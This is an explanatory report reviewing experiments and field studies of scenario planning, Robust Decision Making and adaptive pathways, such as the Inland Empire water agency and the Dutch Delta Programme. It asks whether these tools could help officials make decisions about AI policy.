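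At the first two workshops, the experts gave their judgements before seeing any scenario, again after working through one, and a third time after comparing the results from all the scenarios. At the port, 70% of judgements had changed by the end, but average confidence was almost the same, at 81.1% before and 81.4% after. In two earlier experiments with students, scenarios reduced confidence in one and increased it in the other.

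At the federal agency, 27 experts chose an investment strategy for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The least flexible strategy was to carry out specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money for that kind of infrastructure.

| Strategy recommended | Before the workshop | After comparing scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible | 65% | 50% |
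| Second least flexible | 15% | 15% |
| Second most flexible | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible | 7% | 11% |

This is a fairly large change among people who do such work for a living. On average, each expert moved about two of 13 recommendations away from the least flexible strategy. But the study had no comparison group, because the agencies needed every expert's advice, and a day of ordinary discussion might have changed as many minds. The statistical test also treated the 351 pairs of recommendations as independent, though they came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than it looks.

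It is also hard to say whether the change was an improvement. Setting aside money without choosing a project can be sensible when the future is unclear, but it can also be a way to avoid choosing. The state transport department's questionnaire let experts answer "do not know", so it could have shown whether scenarios made them more ready to decide, but the comparison of their confidence before and after the workshop left those answers out.

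Working through a single scenario tended to shift experts' judgements towards investments that were useful in it. Each expert at the port worked through one scenario, assigned by a draw that balanced the types of organisation in each group. When the group found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the judgements that changed became more favourable to that investment, compared with 47% across all investments. Investments that the group found wasteful lost support in a similar way. Part of this shift may come from a wish to be consistent, since the experts had just voted on how useful each investment was. Even so, whoever picks the scenario can probably influence the answer. A minister might favour restrictions on AI after working through only a scenario about losing control of it, but oppose them after working through only one about cured diseases.

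People who were already certain changed their minds least. At the transport department, working through one scenario changed 36% of the judgements that experts had held with the highest confidence and about 70% of the others. Some of that gap exists only because someone who is already certain cannot become more certain. Still, it suggests that scenarios will have the least effect on officials who are sure that an AI catastrophe is either inevitable or impossible.

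### Can officials understand the results?

Tools can improve understanding even if nobody knows whether they improve decisions. Robust Decision Making (RDM) requires more effort from officials than reading a chart of climate forecasts or completing two minutes of training, because they have to follow an analysis of hundreds of simulated futures.

*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) studied the results of scenario discovery, the step in RDM that finds what a policy's failures have in common. In two experiments, people preferred descriptions that were simpler and more accurate. Analysts can sometimes make a description both simpler and more accurate by merging several uncertain inputs into one. In the licensing example, they could merge the probability of catastrophe and the share of the danger that licensing removes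 into a single figure for how much danger it removes. But people liked merging mainly when the inputs were similar in kind, which these two are not.

The researchers also interviewed experts, who found ordinary scenarios easier to understand and more useful for deciding what a problem covers. They thought computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for comparing options. These opinions don't show whether either kind of scenario improves decisions, since people can find a tool useful without choosing better.

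The wording of analysts' questions also affects the answers they get. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants gave extreme values for the forces that might shape the future. Some were asked for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. The "plausible" values did not differ significantly from the "probable" ones, but the "surprising" values were more extreme. RDM usually starts by asking for plausible ranges. If AI experts respond as these participants did, analysts will get little more than the experts' ordinary forecasts, and the simulations will leave out the futures that matter most. Asking experts what would surprise them is a simple remedy, though the experiment measured only what people imagined, not what they would then decide.

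### Water managers in California

One of the fullest field studies of RDM took place at the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplied water to 800,000 people in southern California. RAND researchers simulated the agency's long-term plan in 200 futures and presented the results at four workshops for agency managers, technical staff, local elected officials and residents. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) describes the workshops, and *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) summarises what participants thought.

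The first three workshops compared RDM with traditional scenarios and with forecasts that gave probabilities. The table shows participants' typical responses to three statements.

| Statement | Traditional scenarios | RDM |
|---|---|---|
| It is easy to explain to decision makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |
| It gives information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
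| It gives results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |

RDM therefore seemed more useful but much harder to explain. That is a serious drawback in a ministry, where officials who understand the analysis still have to defend it to colleagues, legislators and journalists.

After the fourth workshop, 40% of participants thought climate change was more likely to harm the agency than they had before, and 35% thought the consequences would be more serious. But 75% had also become more confident that the agency's planners could cope. People avoid ambiguous bets partly because they feel incompetent, so a tool that shows them what they can do might make them more willing to act. Lempert similarly concludes that analysts should present effective responses along with the uncertainty.

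But participants may have given higher estimates of likelihood because the simulations taught them how a drier climate leads to water shortages, or only because the simulations made the shortages easier to imagine. Parker warns that vivid scenarios can make rare events seem more likely than they are. Officials who work through detailed stories of AI catastrophe could overestimate its likelihood for the same reason.

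The Inland Empire Utilities Agency did change its policy. According to Lempert, the analysis helped it decide to invest more in water efficiency immediately, then monitor the results and adapt. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because the agency committed money. Its interest also lasted, since its later long-term plan, the *2015 IRP* (2015), includes a RAND memo on climate resilience as an appendix. However, the agency might have made the same investments after a conventional study, and there was no similar agency that had not used RDM to compare it with.

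The gains were also simulated, so they do not show the agency's later costs. The existing plan cost more than $3.75 billion in 120 of the 200 futures if the agency never changed it, but in only 30 if the agency updated it as conditions changed. This suggests that much of the benefit can come from agreeing to revise a plan, which officials could do without any simulation.

RAND carried out the analysis that it called "very helpful" to the agency. Lempert helped to create RDM and also worked on the fishery experiment and the 2015 study of scenario discovery. People who design a method tend to choose the questions others use to judge it. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and the researchers did report that participants found RDM hard to explain.

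### Adaptive pathways in the Netherlands and New Zealand

The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood defences and freshwater supply, adopted a version of adaptive pathways in 2011. Ten years later, de Jong, de Vries and Timmermans (2021) noted in *The practice of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands* that little was known about how the approach worked in practice.

Dutch officials' practice differs a good deal from the theory. According to *Governance of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands*, their maps show only the preferred strategy, without alternatives, signposts or points for changing course. They treat tipping points as more movable than the theory allows. They review their strategies on a fixed schedule, although in theory they should do so whenever important new information arrives.

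Officials may have good reasons for these changes, since a map with one route is easier to explain and a fixed schedule is easier to organise. The Delta Programme also has a "Signal Group" that watches for new developments, according to its page *The approach*. But without signposts and alternative routes, officials have lost the parts of the method meant for deciding when to change and what to change to. If the Dutch avoid serious floods, that won't show adaptive pathways work, because they are using only part of the method. The simplified version would be more dangerous for AI, where a measure of capability can grow many times over between scheduled reviews.

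In New Zealand, researchers used a simulation game to introduce regional flood managers to adaptive pathways. *What it took to catalyse uptake of dynamic adaptive pathways planning* (Lawrence and Haasnoot, 2017) reports that officials had until then used the method in few places, mainly for national planning and large infrastructure. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Lawrence, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2019) reports that the game led to a long-term plan that could cope with changes in flood frequency.

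This shows that officials will adopt the method for a real decision, which a satisfaction survey could not show. It is weaker evidence that the game persuaded them, because the flood managers had already asked for better ways to handle uncertainty. Officials who had never asked might have enjoyed the game and gone back to their old plans. Adoption also doesn't show that the method led to a better decision, and the best test of the plan will be floods that may not come for decades.

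The designers of adaptive pathways have also done much of the evaluation of the method. Haasnoot led the 2013 paper that set it out, took part in both New Zealand studies, and led the ten-year review *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (2024).

### Why so few officials use them

Officials have been slow to adopt either method. *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) attributes this partly to the lack of a catalogue of the existing guides and software, which are scattered. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology, the research institute Deltares and other Dutch institutions, asked a mailing list of more than 1,400 researchers and practitioners for suggestions, added their own, and ended up with 28 guides and games and 16 software tools.

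Many of the guides are about water, and most introduce the ideas, while few explain in technical detail how to carry out a particular method. The software covers every main step, but some of it handles large problems poorly. A ministry that wanted to analyse AI policy would therefore find far more explanation of why it should than help with building a model.

A catalogue will help people who already want to use these methods, but Schlumberger and colleagues only asked their community which tools exist. They didn't ask officials why they don't use them. The responses from California suggest another reason: the results are hard to explain to anyone who missed the workshop. Organising the work is also difficult, and Bloemen, Hammer and colleagues (2019), in *DMDU into Practice*, found no general rules for how a government should put such methods into practice. An official who fears blame might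 also dislike a method whose published results show when the chosen policy would fail.

Parker attributes the shortage of good tests to the fact that few people make decisions of this kind, their time is expensive, and their work is hard to reproduce in an experiment. Derbyshire (2022) still defends experiments in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, and distinguishes repeating a study exactly from testing the same idea in a new setting. AI policy needs tests in new settings, because nobody knows whether a result from a fishery would hold for a decision about licensing AI models.

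### Tools for officials deciding on AI

None of the experiments and field studies above involved AI. RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise came closer. Such an exercise records participants' choices, not just whether they enjoyed taking part. But four runs cannot show whether participants made better recommendations than they would have after reading a good briefing.

*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) proposes a structured discussion for officials who are unsure whether to act on an AI system and which policy instrument to use. They would first agree on rules and procedures, then debate what the system means for society, and then reach a decision that somebody is accountable for. The discussion would start from how AI might expand people's abilities and opportunities, because Fourie thinks current approaches focus too much on risk.

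This is an argument for a framework, not a test of one, so it cannot show that the framework would improve officials' decisions. The framework's last stage could help with paralysis because it requires the discussion to end. Starting from benefits could balance scenarios that draw attention to the worst case, though it could also lead officials to neglect a catastrophe. Parker notes that groups often come up with fewer ideas than the same people would working alone, because members discussing one idea are not thinking of others. Officials could reduce that problem by writing down their ideas separately before they meet.

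### Cover for a decision, or a reason to postpone it

Using a recognised method could make a policy with unknown odds of success easier to defend if it failed. An official who had tested the policy against 200 possible futures and decided in advance what would trigger a change could answer critics better than one who had relied on a hunch. Confidence grew at the California workshops, which fits this idea, but the surveys measured confidence in the agency's planners, not fear of blame.

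The same method can also give ministers a respectable reason to postpone a decision, because commissioning a year of simulations looks like action. The $0.3 billion measure for halving the chance of a $100 billion AI accident, for example, was worth adopting whether that chance was 1% or 10%. If its costs and benefits arise evenly over the decade, each year of delay to study the odds loses between $20 million and $470 million in net benefit on average.

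Officials can make misuse harder by saying, before a study begins, which results would lead them to act and when they will decide. The Dutch programme does part of this by sorting decisions into those needed now, those that can wait for the next review and those that can wait longer. Decisions in the second group have a date, though officials may not have said what evidence would settle them.
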